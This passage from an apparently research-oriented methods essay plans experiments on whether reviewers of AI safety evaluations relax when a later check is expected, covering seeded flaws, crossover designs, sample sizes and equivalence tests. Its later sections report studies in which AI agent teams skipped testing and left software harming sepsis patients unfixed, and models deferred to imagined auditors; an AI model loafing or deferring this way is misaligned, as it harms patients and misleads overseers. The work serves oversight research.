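$\Delta_{\text{judging}}$ is the effect of being judged by someone who is also a back-up. Measuring the effect of being judged on its own would require a fourth condition, in which a colleague reads the report only after it is too late to correct anything. Few review teams have enough people for that.

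### What reviewers read before they start

Reviewers in all three conditions need the same time, tools and kind of material. It is harder to keep anonymity and stakes the same.

Signing a report could change reviewers' behaviour even if nobody judged the findings, so reviewers should sign in every condition, not just the judged one, with a promise that their managers won't see individual results. The conditions then differ only in whether a colleague reads the signed report. Reviewers will also know that the experimenters are scoring everyone's findings, so even the sole checkers will feel somewhat observed. That may shrink the differences between conditions, but it doesn't favour any one of them.

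A missed error also has to have some consequence. Otherwise, a back-up has nothing to repair, and there is little reason for the blinded condition to differ from the sole-checker condition. One modest consequence is that the safety team will plan its next round of tests using the corrected packages, which will still contain any real errors that nobody reported.

All reviewers could receive this text:

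> You have three hours for this package of 60 items. Mark each item as sound or flawed. Report every flaw you find, even if you think you have found enough to reject the package. For each flaw, say where it is, what is wrong and how sure you are. Please sign your report. Your manager will not see it. The research team will score all reports in the same way. The safety team will correct the errors that reviewers report and use the package to plan its next tests. Errors that nobody reports will stay in. We drew lots to decide whether a colleague checks this package after you, so the result has nothing to do with how important or risky the package is.

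Two further sentences set the condition:

| Condition | Message |
|---|---|
| Sole checker | No colleague will check this package after you. You will not receive a list of what you missed. |
| Blinded | A colleague will check this whole package after you, without seeing your report. You will not receive a list of what you missed. |
| Judged | A colleague will check this whole package after you and then read your signed report. At the end of the study, the colleague will send you a list of what you missed. |

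None of the messages mentions responsibility or safety. If sole checkers were told that everything depends on them, they might work harder because of that sentence rather than because they were checking alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) dealt with the same problem in *Aligning AI Teams* when they compared single AI agents with teams. Some of their team instructions stressed safety, so they also tested a single agent whose instructions stressed it. Without that comparison, they could have mistaken the effect of mentioning safety for a gain from reorganising the team.

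Reviewers also need some idea of how good the later check is. In the laboratory, first checkers may have stayed careful because they had no reason to trust a second checker they didn't know. If a pilot shows that second checkers find about half of what the first ones miss, the blinded and judged messages can both include that figure.

### Drawing lots so that the message is true

Cymek's participants had simulated partners who were made to seem real. A company that did this to its own staff would be deceiving people who need to believe its later messages. It can avoid the deception by having someone outside the review team randomly choose which packages get a later check, and then carrying out exactly those checks. The message can truthfully tell reviewers whether a package was chosen.

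Reviewers who know that a lottery assigned the later checks also have no reason to take one as a sign that a package contains more errors. Otherwise they might, because companies tend to send their most worrying material for a second look. That expectation could change how much they check, since in Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers, the stated error rate was enough to determine whether most of them checked anything.

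The BMJ, a medical journal, has already run such a lottery on real reviews. In *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted on the web* (2010), van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans randomised 558 submitted papers into two groups. Reviewers in one group learned that their signed reports might appear on the journal's website, while reports in the other group would go only to the paper's author. The journal did post reviews alongside the papers it published from the first group.

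Reviewers learned which group they were in only after they had agreed to review, and none then withdrew. This order is worth copying because if people learn their condition before they agree, those who dislike being judged can avoid the judged condition, and the groups will no longer be comparable.

Reviewers who expected that their reports might be published spent 182 minutes on them, compared with 157 minutes for the other reviewers. Editors rated the two groups' reports almost the same, at 3.40 and 3.36 on a five-point scale. Publication lets others judge a reviewer's work but doesn't correct its mistakes, so the trial comes closer to testing the effect of being judged than the effect of having a back-up. However, 55% of the people the journal approached declined to take part. The most common reason was lack of time, but van Rooyen and colleagues point out that those who agreed may already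 have been the more careful reviewers. An AI company should therefore record who declines to take part in its own test, and be wary of applying the result to them.

The company could announce a true probability of a later check instead of the result of a draw. Some reviewers would hear that one package in five gets a later check, and others that four in five do. The experimenters would draw the packages to be checked after the reports were in. This is closer to ordinary work, in which people are rarely certain what will happen to their reports, but it makes the effect harder to detect. If a certain later check lowers the catch rate by ten points and people respond in proportion to the probability, the two groups will differ by only six points. People may not respond in proportion, since "four in five" can feel like a certainty.

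### Who works under which condition

The experimenters can assign each reviewer to one condition for the whole study, move each reviewer through all three conditions, or change the procedure one team at a time.

With separate groups, each reviewer hears only one message and can't carry habits from one condition into another. But reviewers differ in skill, and chance may put the best ones in the same group. In a group of six, replacing one person who catches 80% of the flaws with one who catches 40% lowers the group's catch rate by almost seven points. If reviewers compare messages with each other, sole checkers may also wonder whether someone will look at their packages after all.

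A crossover removes most of the problem of differences in skill between reviewers. Its main risk is carry-over. A reviewer who stops opening the logs in a blinded week may not start again in a sole-checker week, which makes $\Delta$ look smaller than it is. A reviewer who saves energy for the sole-checker week makes $\Delta$ look larger than it is. Reviewers who have seen all three messages can also guess what the study is about.

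In a staggered change, no team has a later check at first, and then teams get one in random order, one team at a time, until all of them have it. The study can run for months, which gives people time to learn how much they can rely on the later stage. No laboratory session on first checkers allowed that. But other things can change during those months. Suppose that practice raises everyone's catch rate by three points a month and that a later check lowers it by five. A team that gets the later check halfway through a six-month study will average four points higher in the second half than in the first, because practice adds nine points and the later check takes away five. The experimenters therefore have to compare each team with teams that haven't yet changed, in the same month, and a company with three or four review teams has few such comparisons.

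The crossover is probably the best choice for a first test, because AI review teams are small and their members' skills vary. There are six possible orders for three conditions, and each reviewer gets one of them by lot:

| Order | Week 1, flaw set A | Week 2, flaw set B | Week 3, flaw set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sole checker | Blinded | Judged |
| 2 | Sole checker | Judged | Blinded |
| 3 | Blinded | Sole checker | Judged |
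| 4 | Blinded | Judged | Sole checker |
| 5 | Judged | Sole checker | Blinded |
| 6 | Judged | Blinded | Sole checker |

Everyone reads the same set of seeded flaws in the same week, so nobody can pass on the answers to a colleague who hasn't reached that set. If equal numbers of reviewers follow each order, every set appears equally often in every condition, so an easy set or a tiring week affects all three alike. Reviewers in the judged condition get their lists of missed flaws only after week 3, because earlier feedback could teach them to find more flaws in the remaining packages.

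The first week also works as a small experiment with separate groups, because no reviewer has yet worked under another condition. If its results differ greatly from those of later weeks, the difference could reflect carry-over from earlier conditions or, in a small team, chance.

### Choosing the seeded flaws

The flaws should resemble mistakes that people and software really make in AI evaluations, and the package has to contain the evidence that exposes them. Four kinds cover a good deal of the work:

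| Kind | Example | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken score | A table gives a refusal rate of 94%, but the model refused 84 of 100 harmful requests | Score log |
| Skipped test category | The plan lists eight kinds of cyberattack, the results cover seven, and the overall average hides the gap | Test plan |
| Broken grader | The grader counts any answer that opens with an apology as a refusal, even if the model then gives the instructions | Full transcript |
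| Unsupported safety claim | The draft says that the model doesn't deceive users during long tasks, but the tests it cites contain only single questions | Cited tests |

For each flaw, the experimenters write down what a reviewer has to report to get credit. "The refusal numbers look high" should not count as finding the mistaken score. Someone who didn't plant the flaw then tries to confirm it from the package alone. The same person should also look for unplanned errors nearby, like the ones Bertović discovered only after the experiment.

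#### How hard they should be

People who plant errors know where to look, so they easily overestimate how obvious the errors are. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent three papers to 607 experienced BMJ reviewers. Each paper contained nine major methodological errors, such as a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, and five minor ones. On average, reviewers found 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the major errors in the three papers, or about 30%.

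A sensible target is a catch rate of about 40 to 70% for each flaw. This leaves room for the rate to rise or fall and avoids the ceiling that made Bertović's result hard to interpret. The target has to apply to each flaw, not just to the average. If reviewers catch half the flaws 95% of the time and the other half 15% of the time, the average is 55%, which is within the target range. But a moderate change in care might barely affect the results, because reviewers would still catch nearly all the easy flaws and miss most of the hard ones.

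Experimenters can't judge how hard a flaw is to catch by how serious it looks. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 scientific papers and tested twelve AI review systems on them. They graded the errors as subtle, clear or blatant. For general errors in machine learning papers, the better systems caught 71% of the subtle ones, 45% of the clear ones and 81% of the blatant ones. The "subtle" errors included typos, which are easy to spot, while the "clear" ones included conflicts between a paper's methods and its results.

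Measuring how hard the flaws are for the review team requires a pilot with people of similar experience. The pilot reviewers should get the sole-checker message, and they can't take part in the main test. The pilot will sort flaws by difficulty only roughly. If five of ten pilot reviewers catch a flaw, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 24% to 76%. This rough sorting is enough to remove flaws that everyone or nobody finds, and to build three sets with similar average catch rates and the same mix of flaw types.

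The sets will still differ somewhat, so each has to appear in every condition. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) reported that reviewers in the same BMJ trial who received no training found, on average, 2.13 of the nine major errors in the second paper and 2.71 in the third, a rise of six percentage points. If they had read the second paper as sole checkers and the third while expecting a later check, that rise would have looked like an effect of the message.

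Some of the rise may have come from reviewers dropping out. Those who left after the first paper had found 2.11 errors in it on average, compared with 2.67 for those who stayed. In a crossover, someone who leaves after the first week can't be compared with themselves, so it's worth scheduling all three packages as part of the reviewers' normal hours.

#### How many to put in one package

Including more flaws in each package gives more data per hour of reviewing, but one flaw may affect whether a reviewer catches another. A glaring error could distract the reviewer from a subtle one, or make the reviewer check more carefully.

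Zubeldia and colleagues planted four errors in each altered copy of a paper and checked whether detection of one error depended on how severe the other three were. The systems caught 47% of errors when the worst of the other three was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. The drop of about five points between clear and blatant was compatible with no effect, but also with a loss of nearly 12 points. No altered copy contained just one error, so the benchmark couldn't be used to test whether the presence of other errors makes a difference at all. The reviewers were also AI systems, which may be distracted by different things than people are.

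Reviewers seem to change how they check when a paper contains several flaws. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer who had unknowingly received one of the BMJ's altered papers recalled listing three "fatal flaws" and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted more. Three fatal flaws are enough to reject a paper, so the reviewer wasn't being careless, but an experimenter who counted only the errors reported would have recorded every other error as a miss. Schroter and colleagues suspected that other reviewers had also stopped early because they had found enough to reject the paper. Some reviewers in their trial realised that someone had corrupted the papers on purpose, and searched harder.

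This is why the sample instructions ask for every flaw. The flaws should be ones that the company would correct individually, and none should be serious enough to get the whole package rejected. Five or six in 60 items would still be more than many real packages contain, but probably not enough to make reviewers suspect a test on every page. Each package should contain the same number of flaws, so that any influence they have on one another is similar in all three conditions. That influence could still make the measured effect larger or smaller than it would be in ordinary work.

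### What to record

The catch rate is the main outcome, and the experimenters should commit to it before they see any results. But it depends both on whether reviewers notice a problem and on whether they decide to report it. Reviewers who expect a later check might read just as carefully but report fewer of their doubts.

Counting false alarms helps to distinguish the two. Suppose that the reviewers in each group judge 20 flawed items and 180 sound ones:

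| | Flaws caught | False alarms | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole checkers | 12 of 20 | 9 of 180 | 1.90 |
| Less attentive | 10 of 20 | 9 of 180 | 1.64 |
| Equally attentive, but slower to report | 10 of 20 | 5 of 180 | 1.91 |
| Less attentive, but quicker to report | 12 of 20 | 18 of 180 | 1.53 |

The last column is a standard measure of how well people tell flawed items from sound ones, whatever their willingness to report:

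$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate}).$$

$z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes about −1.64. The two middle rows show the same fall in catch rate, from 60% to 50%, but in one the reviewers have become worse at recognising flaws, while in the other they recognise flaws as well as before and report only the ones they are sure of. In the last row the catch rate hasn't changed, although these reviewers are the worst of the four at telling flawed items from sound ones. They catch as many flaws as before because they flag items more readily, including twice as many sound ones.

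Zubeldia and colleagues observed this trade-off when they gave GPT-5.5 a short list of the kinds of error to look for. Its catch rate on astrophysics papers rose from 61% to 69%, but the share of its flags on unaltered papers that were false rose from 9% to 17%.

The instructions ask for a verdict on every item because the experimenters need one to calculate $d'$. They also ask reviewers how sure they are, because a fall in doubtful reports but not in confident ones would suggest that reviewers had become more reluctant to report. Deliberate look-alikes, such as an odd score with a full explanation in the log, can produce only some of the false alarms. In Cymek's letter searches, the look-alike letter F accounted for only about a quarter to a third of false alarms, and the rest came from people marking random noise. Scorers therefore need to check the reports on other items too.

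The people who score the reports must not know which condition each came from. In the BMJ training trial, two raters who didn't know a reviewer's group separately counted the major errors and agreed very closely. An AI model could do the first round of scoring. Zubeldia and colleagues compared their panel of AI judges with a person on one paper, and the two agreed on 127 of 132 decisions. In all five disagreements, the panel gave credit where the person did not, so a person should at least check the credits the model gives.

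Time is easy to log but hard to interpret. The BMJ reviewers who faced publication took longer without writing better reports. It's more informative to record which evidence people open. Every seeded flaw has a particular log, plan or transcript that exposes it, so the catch rate splits into two parts:

$$\text{catch rate} = \text{share of flaws whose evidence the reviewer opens} \times \text{share of those caught}.$$

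If lucky guesses don't count, a sole checker who opens the evidence for 80% of the flaws and catches 75% of those has a catch rate of 60%. The rate would fall to 48% if the reviewer opened the evidence for only 64% of the flaws and read it just as well, or if they still opened it for 80% but caught only 60% of those flaws. In the first case, the company could require reviewers to open the logs, but that wouldn't help with a reviewer who opens them and doesn't read them properly.

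A reviewer may not open evidence even when it is easy to get. Zubeldia and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code detailed reviewing instructions and access to the papers that each article cited. It never retrieved any of those papers and caught 27% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics. A system that had to retrieve the cited papers caught 47%.

### Checking that reviewers believed the message

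Reviewers at AI companies know that their models go through several reviews, so they may not believe a message saying that nobody will check a package after them. The message is easier to believe about one package of old test material than about a whole model, but the experimenters still need to ask the reviewers whether they believed it.

They should ask whether reviewers understood the message before the work starts, and whether they believed it afterwards. Cymek had participants fill in a questionnaire about their instructions after a practice round, and cleared up misunderstandings before the search began. Asking about belief at that point would be risky, because it could suggest that there is something to doubt. After each package, reviewers can answer four questions:

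1. Did you expect a colleague to check this package after you?
2. Did you expect that colleague to read your report?
3. Of the flaws you missed, what share did you expect someone else to catch?
4. How likely did you think it was that anyone would tell you what you had missed?

The last two answers are estimates of $r$ and $s$ from the cost example. They show whether reviewers saw the later check as a back-up in the blinded condition and felt judged by it in the judged condition. If the answers hardly differ between conditions, we can learn little about the effect of expecting later checks from finding no difference in catch rates.

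The main analysis should include all reviewers in the condition they drew, even those who didn't believe the message. Dropping the disbelievers can make the groups less comparable, which defeats the purpose of the lottery. Suppose the most experienced reviewers are also the most sceptical about being sole checkers. Dropping them would lower the sole checkers' average catch rate and make later checks look better than they are. Keeping the disbelievers will dilute the result, however. If a later check really lowers the catch rate by eight points, but a quarter of the sole checkers expect one anyway, the measured drop will be about six.

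### Rehearsing with AI reviewers

Before any employee sees the packages, the company can run the whole test on AI models. This is cheap, since the most expensive system Zubeldia and colleagues tested cost $2.41 per paper. A model can also read the same package for the first time under all three messages, which a person can't do, because each run starts with no memory of the others.

A rehearsal can reveal faults in the test. If no model catches a flaw, the file that exposes it may be missing. If many runs flag an item that nobody altered, it may contain a real error. The experimenters can also check whether the logs record what they should and whether the scorers can apply the answer key. But they still need to run the pilot with people. Three leading models given the same one-sentence prompt caught 61%, 37% and 12% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, and it isn't clear which of them,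 if any, finds the same things difficult as a human reviewer does.

Models can also become less careful in groups. In one task, Srinivasan and colleagues asked either a single AI agent or a team of nine to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They ran each model about 30 times in each set-up. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents'. The teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the problem once they knew about it. Across all five models, single agents had a 24-point advantage, which shrank to four points once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours.

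That looks a lot like people leaving a job to one another, and it supports recording what reviewers open and test as well as what they report. But the eight agents each wrote their own part of the program under a manager, rather than checking the same material in turn. Some may have ignored problems elsewhere because their instructions gave them a narrower job. The size of the gap also varied greatly. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview's teams scored only three points worse than its single agents. All the models were from Anthropic.

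Results from one model may not apply to another. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) told models that other AI auditors were involved in a task. With two auditors, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of problems fell from 100% to 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no loafing on any of the tasks. The imaginary auditors also favoured a wrong answer, so the drop in accuracy mixes reduced effort with conformity. In one case, 68% of the models' reasoning was valid but only 23% of the final answers were right, which suggests that the models had often done the work and then deferred to the auditors. A rehearsal of the protocol avoids this problem because first checkers never see anyone else's answer.

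*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) separates teamwork from ability by scoring each model only on tasks that it could solve alone. A rehearsal could likewise use only flaws that the model can find as a sole checker, but selecting flaws this way can make the model seem to check less carefully when it doesn't. Suppose that a model catches each flaw in 60% of runs, whatever the message. If the experimenters keep only the flaws that it caught in one sole-checker run, its catch rate in that run becomes 100% by construction. In the next run, its catch rate will be about 60% under any message, so a message that mentions a later check will seem to have lowered it by 40 points. Wu and colleagues avoid this error by also running each task in a team where nothing goes wrong, and comparing that with the real test. In a rehearsal, the experimenters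 should choose the flaws from one batch of runs and compare the three messages in a fresh batch.

Even a careful rehearsal can't predict $\Delta$ for people. A model doesn't get tired, has no career that missed errors could damage, and doesn't remember that the second checker caught everything last month. If it checks less carefully after reading that a colleague will also check the package, it may only be imitating what people write about such situations. If a company's first checker is itself an AI model, however, the rehearsal is the real test for that stage, and the company has to repeat it whenever it changes the model.

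## How many reviewers and flaws the test needs

An AI model can repeat a rehearsal hundreds of times, but a company may have only a dozen people who do this kind of review. The number of reviewers the test needs depends on how large a drop in carefulness the company wants to detect, how much reviewers differ in skill, and how many flaws are in the work each one reviews.

Suppose that expecting a later check lowers the catch rate from 60% to 50%. The company uses a two-sided 5% test, so if expecting a later check made no difference, the company would have a 5% chance of wrongly finding a drop or a rise. It also wants 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the ten-point drop is real.

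### Separate groups

The simplest case to calculate is one in which each reviewer reads a single flaw and either catches it or doesn't. A yes-or-no result with probability $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 at a catch rate of 60% and 0.25 at 50%. The number of results needed in each condition is

$$n = \frac{(1.960 + 0.842)^2 \times (0.24 + 0.25)}{(0.60 - 0.50)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.49}{0.01} \approx 385.$$

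The 1.960 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The formula appears in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, and a slightly different one in *Statistical primer* gives 388. Halving the drop roughly quadruples the number of results needed, so detecting a drop from 60% to 55% takes about 1,530 per condition.

Nobody would hire 385 reviewers to read one flaw each. If everyone reads ten flaws, 39 people produce enough results, but those results are not independent. A skilled reviewer tends to catch most of the ten and a weak one tends to miss most of them, so ten results from one person carry less information than ten results from ten people. The *intraclass correlation* measures how much more alike two results from the same reviewer are than results from different reviewers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. With a correlation of 0.2,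 the required number of results grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

$$1 + (10 - 1) \times 0.2 = 2.8.$$

The company then needs 385 × 2.8 = 1,078 results per condition, or about 108 reviewers. That makes 216 reviewers for two conditions and 324 for three. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, describe this adjustment as the simplest approach and warn that its assumptions don't always hold. For example, 108 reviewers would be too few if some finished only half of their material.

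The intraclass correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. It implies that reviewers' true catch rates have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, which is wide for people doing the same job. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most intraclass correlations in practice lie between 0 and 0.20, but those studies mainly group students by class, while this test groups flaws by reviewer. The letter searches are a closer comparison, and Cymek's published averages and test statistics imply correlations of roughly 0.07 in the blinded experiment and 0.13 in the non-blinded one, so 0.2 is fairly cautious for separate groups.

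### The crossover

A crossover needs far fewer people, because differences in skill mostly cancel out. With two conditions and ten flaws under each, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The variance of a single result is 0.245, the average of 0.24 and 0.25.
2. With an intraclass correlation of 0.2, a fifth of that variance comes from differences in skill, which cancel out. The remaining 0.196 does not.
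3. Averaging over ten flaws reduces 0.196 to 0.0196.
4. The difference between two such averages has twice that variance, or 0.0392.

The number of reviewers is then 7.85 × 0.0392 / 0.01, or about 31 in total.

This assumes that a later check lowers everyone's catch rate by the same ten points. More plausibly, some people relax a lot and others hardly at all. If the true effect has a standard deviation of ten points between people, about one reviewer in six catches more flaws when expecting a later check. This variation adds 0.10², or 0.01, to the variance, bringing the total to 0.0492 and the number of reviewers needed to 39. All these figures use the normal curve. The *t*-distribution, which is more accurate for small samples, adds about two people to each of the crossover figures.

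A higher intraclass correlation makes a design with separate groups less efficient but helps the crossover, where more of the variation cancels out. The last column of the table includes how much the effect varies between people.

| Intraclass correlation | Spread of reviewers' catch rates (SD) | Separate groups: reviewers per condition | Crossover: reviewers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 points | 74 | 43 |
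| 0.2 | 22 points | 108 | 39 |
| 0.4 | 31 points | 177 | 31 |

The crossover figures hold only if reviewers' habits don't carry over from one condition to the next. They are also based on ten flaws under each message, but a package of 60 items holds only five or six. With six flaws per package and one package per condition, the number of reviewers needed rises from 39 to 60. The protocol tests two differences, the effect of having a back-up and the effect of being judged. Keeping the chance of any false positive at 5% across both tests takes about a fifth more reviewers.

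### Why the flaws are a sample too

The company wants to know about the flaws in its next release. The seeded flaws are only a few examples of those, but the calculation so far treats them as the only ones that matter. Reviewers who expect a later check might skip reading full transcripts, which is slow, but still compare a score with its log, which is quick. If most of the seeded flaws needed the slow work, the experiment would exaggerate the drop. Recruiting more reviewers wouldn't help, because they would all be tested on the same unrepresentative flaws.

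Psychologists often ignore the variation between the targets that participants respond to, which makes chance findings look significant. In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2016) cite a research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets. They think ignoring this variation explains many failed replications.

Their formula for a counterbalanced design, in which every flaw appears under both messages, fits the crossover. Let $R$ be the number of reviewers, $m$ the number of flaws each of them reads under each message, and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the effect between flaws. With the earlier assumptions, the variance of the estimated $\Delta$ is

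$$V = \frac{0.392/m + 0.01}{R} + \frac{\tau^2}{2m}.$$

Adding reviewers shrinks the first part, but only adding flaws shrinks the second. To detect a ten-point drop with 80% power, $V$ must be no more than (0.10/2.802)², or about 0.00127. The table shows how many reviewers that takes if the effect varies between flaws by ten points ($\tau = 0.10$).

| Flaws under each message | Reviewers needed if only these flaws matter | Reviewers needed if they represent flaws in general |
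|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 171 |
| 10 | 39 | 64 |
| 20 | 24 | 29 |
| 30 | 19 | 21 |

With three packages of six flaws, the protocol does better than the first row because each comparison draws on all 18 flaws, but it still needs about 105 reviewers. The number needed is very sensitive to $\tau$, which nobody has measured for AI reviews. With ten flaws under each message, the company would need about 330 reviewers if $\tau$ were 15 points, and no number would be enough if it were 16.

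The company can add more flaws to the study without giving anyone more to read by dividing the reviewers into batches and giving each batch its own flaws. Judd and colleagues recommend this when each response is a burden on the participants. With three batches and 20 different flaws for each, the study needs 45 reviewers instead of 64. The company has to write and pilot 60 flaws instead of 20, but it may find that easier than hiring 19 more reviewers.

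The protocol rotates the flaw sets through all the conditions, which also increases statistical power. Judd and colleagues plot power for a design where each condition has its own targets. With eight highly variable targets, the chance of detecting a medium-sized effect levels off at roughly 20%, however many people take part.

### What the earlier experiments could detect

Studies with different outcomes are easier to compare in standard deviations. The usual measure, $d$, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. For 80% power, each group needs about

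$$n = \frac{2 \times 7.85}{d^2}$$

people. Cymek's groups of about 20 could therefore reliably detect only effects near $d = 0.9$. In those experiments, that means a difference of about 14 points in catch rate when the check was blinded and 17 when it wasn't. Cymek had planned for large differences between groups, and these are large.

The average loafing effect in the 1993 meta-analysis was 0.44. Detecting an effect that small takes about 82 people per group. An experiment with 20 per group would detect it a little over a quarter of the time.

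Bertović tested 29 people twice, so the effect should be measured against the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two scores. The experiment could reliably detect an average change of about half that standard deviation. It was more sensitive than Cymek's experiments, but catch rates were nearly perfect, which left little difference to detect.

These figures describe what the experiments could be expected to find before anyone had seen the data. Researchers also used power to interpret null results, arguing that if a study had high power to detect an effect and didn't find it, the true effect was probably smaller. Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, no longer recommend this, because better methods use the results themselves.

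### How to read a null result

A result that isn't statistically significant may mean that there is no effect large enough to matter, or that the study was too small to tell. Researchers often confuse the two. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of those checked relied on a non-significant result.

#### Deciding what would matter

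To tell the two apart, the company first has to choose a *smallest effect of interest*, the smallest drop in catch rate that would change how it organises its reviews. It should do this before the test, or it may be tempted to pick a number that suits the result.

The number of extra flaws that would escape is a good basis for the choice. Suppose that first checkers report 120 real flaws a year and catch 60% of seeded ones. If real flaws are about as hard to find as seeded ones, the material contained about 200 real flaws. If the catch rate fell by ten percentage points, 20 more of them would get past the first checker. If the later stage catches 70% of those, six more flaws a year would escape altogether.

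The managers might decide that three extra escapes a year would justify a change. The smallest effect of interest is then

$$\frac{3}{200 \times (1 - 0.70)} = 0.05,$$

or five percentage points. A company that worries mainly about missed deception should do this calculation for deception alone, and may accept far fewer escapes.

#### The equivalence test

An *equivalence test* asks whether the data rule out every effect at least as large as the smallest effect of interest. It consists of two one-sided tests, one against a loss of five points and one against a gain of five. In practice, the experimenters can calculate a 90% confidence interval for $\Delta$ and see whether all of it lies between −5 and +5. They can combine this with the ordinary test, which asks whether the 95% interval excludes zero. There are four possible outcomes:

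| Estimate of $\Delta$ | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.3 to +3.3 | −3.9 to +3.9 | No effect large enough to matter |
| −2.5 | −4.1 to −0.9 | −4.5 to −0.5 | A real loss, but too small to matter |
| −9 | −13.9 to −4.1 | −14.9 to −3.1 | A real loss, probably large enough to matter |
| −4 | −12.2 to +4.2 | −13.8 to +5.8 | Undecided |

A small team will usually get the last result. Reporting it as "We found no significant difference" would be accurate, but it would badly mislead a board deciding whether to rely on its later stages.

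Cymek's experiments are more informative by this standard than their size suggests. The 90% interval for $\Delta$ runs from about +2 to +18 points in the blinded experiment and from −1 to +20 in the non-blinded one. Both intervals exclude a five-point loss, though neither excludes a substantial gain. They exclude the loss only because the first checkers happened to score well above the sole checkers. If the groups had scored the same, the intervals would have been about −8 to +8 and −11 to +11, which include a five-point loss. The intervals also apply only to Cymek's 36 letters, so they are little guide to other kinds of flaw. Bertović's results section gives no standard deviations for the two conditions, so readers can't run the same test on them.

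Ruling out a small effect takes many reviewers. In a crossover with ten flaws under each message, Lakens's formula gives about 43 reviewers for 80% power to rule out effects of ten points in either direction, if the true average effect is zero. For five points, it gives 169. A company that would welcome a gain needs to rule out only a loss, which takes 31 reviewers for ten points and 122 for five. But if the flaws are meant to represent flaws in general, and the effect varies between them by ten points, 20 flaws are too few for the two-sided five-point test, even with a thousand reviewers. The test would need at least 35 flaws.

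#### A Bayesian estimate

Managers may have to decide how to organise reviews even if the equivalence test is inconclusive. A Bayesian estimate gives them probabilities for the possible values of $\Delta$. The experimenters start with a *prior*, a distribution showing how likely they considered each value before the test, and update it with the data.

The undecided result is an estimate of −4 points with a standard error of 5. If the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of ten points, so that moderate losses and gains both seem plausible, the updated estimate is −3.2 points. The chance of a loss greater than five points is then about 34%, the chance of an effect within five points of zero is about 62%, and the chance of a gain greater than five points is about 3%. A manager can weigh the one-in-three chance of a meaningful loss against the effort of telling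 reviewers what they missed.

The answer depends on the prior. If the experimenters had expected smaller effects and used a prior with a standard deviation of five points, the chance of a meaningful loss would be about 20%. They should choose the prior before the test and also report the results under a few reasonable alternatives. If the alternatives lead to different decisions, they need more data.

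### What a small team can do

#### More flaws for each reviewer

Having each reviewer read more flaws can't fully replace recruiting more reviewers, because only more reviewers average out the differences in how individuals respond to a later check. In *How Many Participants?*, Miller (2023) simulated studies of 19 reaction-time effects, holding the total number of trials fixed. For most effects, many participants with a few trials each gave more power than few participants with many trials each. Using more people with fewer trials each can fail when the seeded flaws represent flaws in general, because giving each reviewer fewer flaws then also means a smaller sample of flaws. In the earlier table, 171 reviewers per message with six flaws each do no better than 29 with 20 flaws each, although they produce 1,026 results per message instead of 580.

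To draw conclusions about reviewers in general, a team of 12 would need well over 100 flaws under each message. At six flaws per package and one package a week, that would take more than thirty weeks. Putting 30 flaws in each package would be quicker, but half the items would then be flawed, and reviewers would soon notice.

A company may care only about the 12 people it employs, however. If all of them take part, the experimenters don't have to treat them as a sample from a larger group, so variation in the effect between people no longer adds to the uncertainty. The test then needs about 30 flaws under each message, or ten packages per person. The result may not apply to people the company hires later.

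#### Adding up results over several releases

Ten packages are hard to fit in before one release, but two per release, one under each message, are manageable. After five releases, the team of 12 would have its 30 flaws under each message, and its reviewers would have had time to get to know the later stage.

Each release needs new flaws, because reviewers will remember the old ones. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* gives another reason. Repeating a study with the same materials can't show whether the original result depended on quirks of those materials.

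Stopping as soon as a result looks significant also raises the company's chance of a false positive. If it tests at the 5% level after each of five releases and stops at the first positive result, that chance is about 14%. To keep it at 5%, the company can test only once, at the end, or use a stricter threshold of about 1.6% each time.

#### Measuring effort

Each package contains 60 items but only six seeded flaws, and the software can record whether the reviewer opened the evidence for each item. If opening evidence varies between items and people about as much as catching flaws does, a crossover with one package per condition would need 13 reviewers to detect a ten-point drop in the share of items whose evidence was opened, compared with 60 to detect a ten-point drop in the catch rate. Similarly, in Cymek's non-blinded experiment, search time differed between the first and second checkers,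 but the number of targets found did not.

Effort measures can therefore give a small team an early warning, though they don't show how carefully reviewers read what they open. The team also has to convert a drop in the share of evidence opened into missed flaws. If reviewers catch 75% of the flaws whose evidence they open, a ten-point drop in the share opened lowers the catch rate by 7.5 points, provided they are equally likely to skip flawed and sound items.

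#### Pooling across companies

Combining results from several companies is the best way to learn about reviewers in general. A single team of 12, with six flaws under each message, has only about a 20% chance of detecting a ten-point drop. If six such teams run the same protocol, each with its own set of flaws to find, their combined results have about an 83% chance of detecting it, as long as the average effect is the same at every company.

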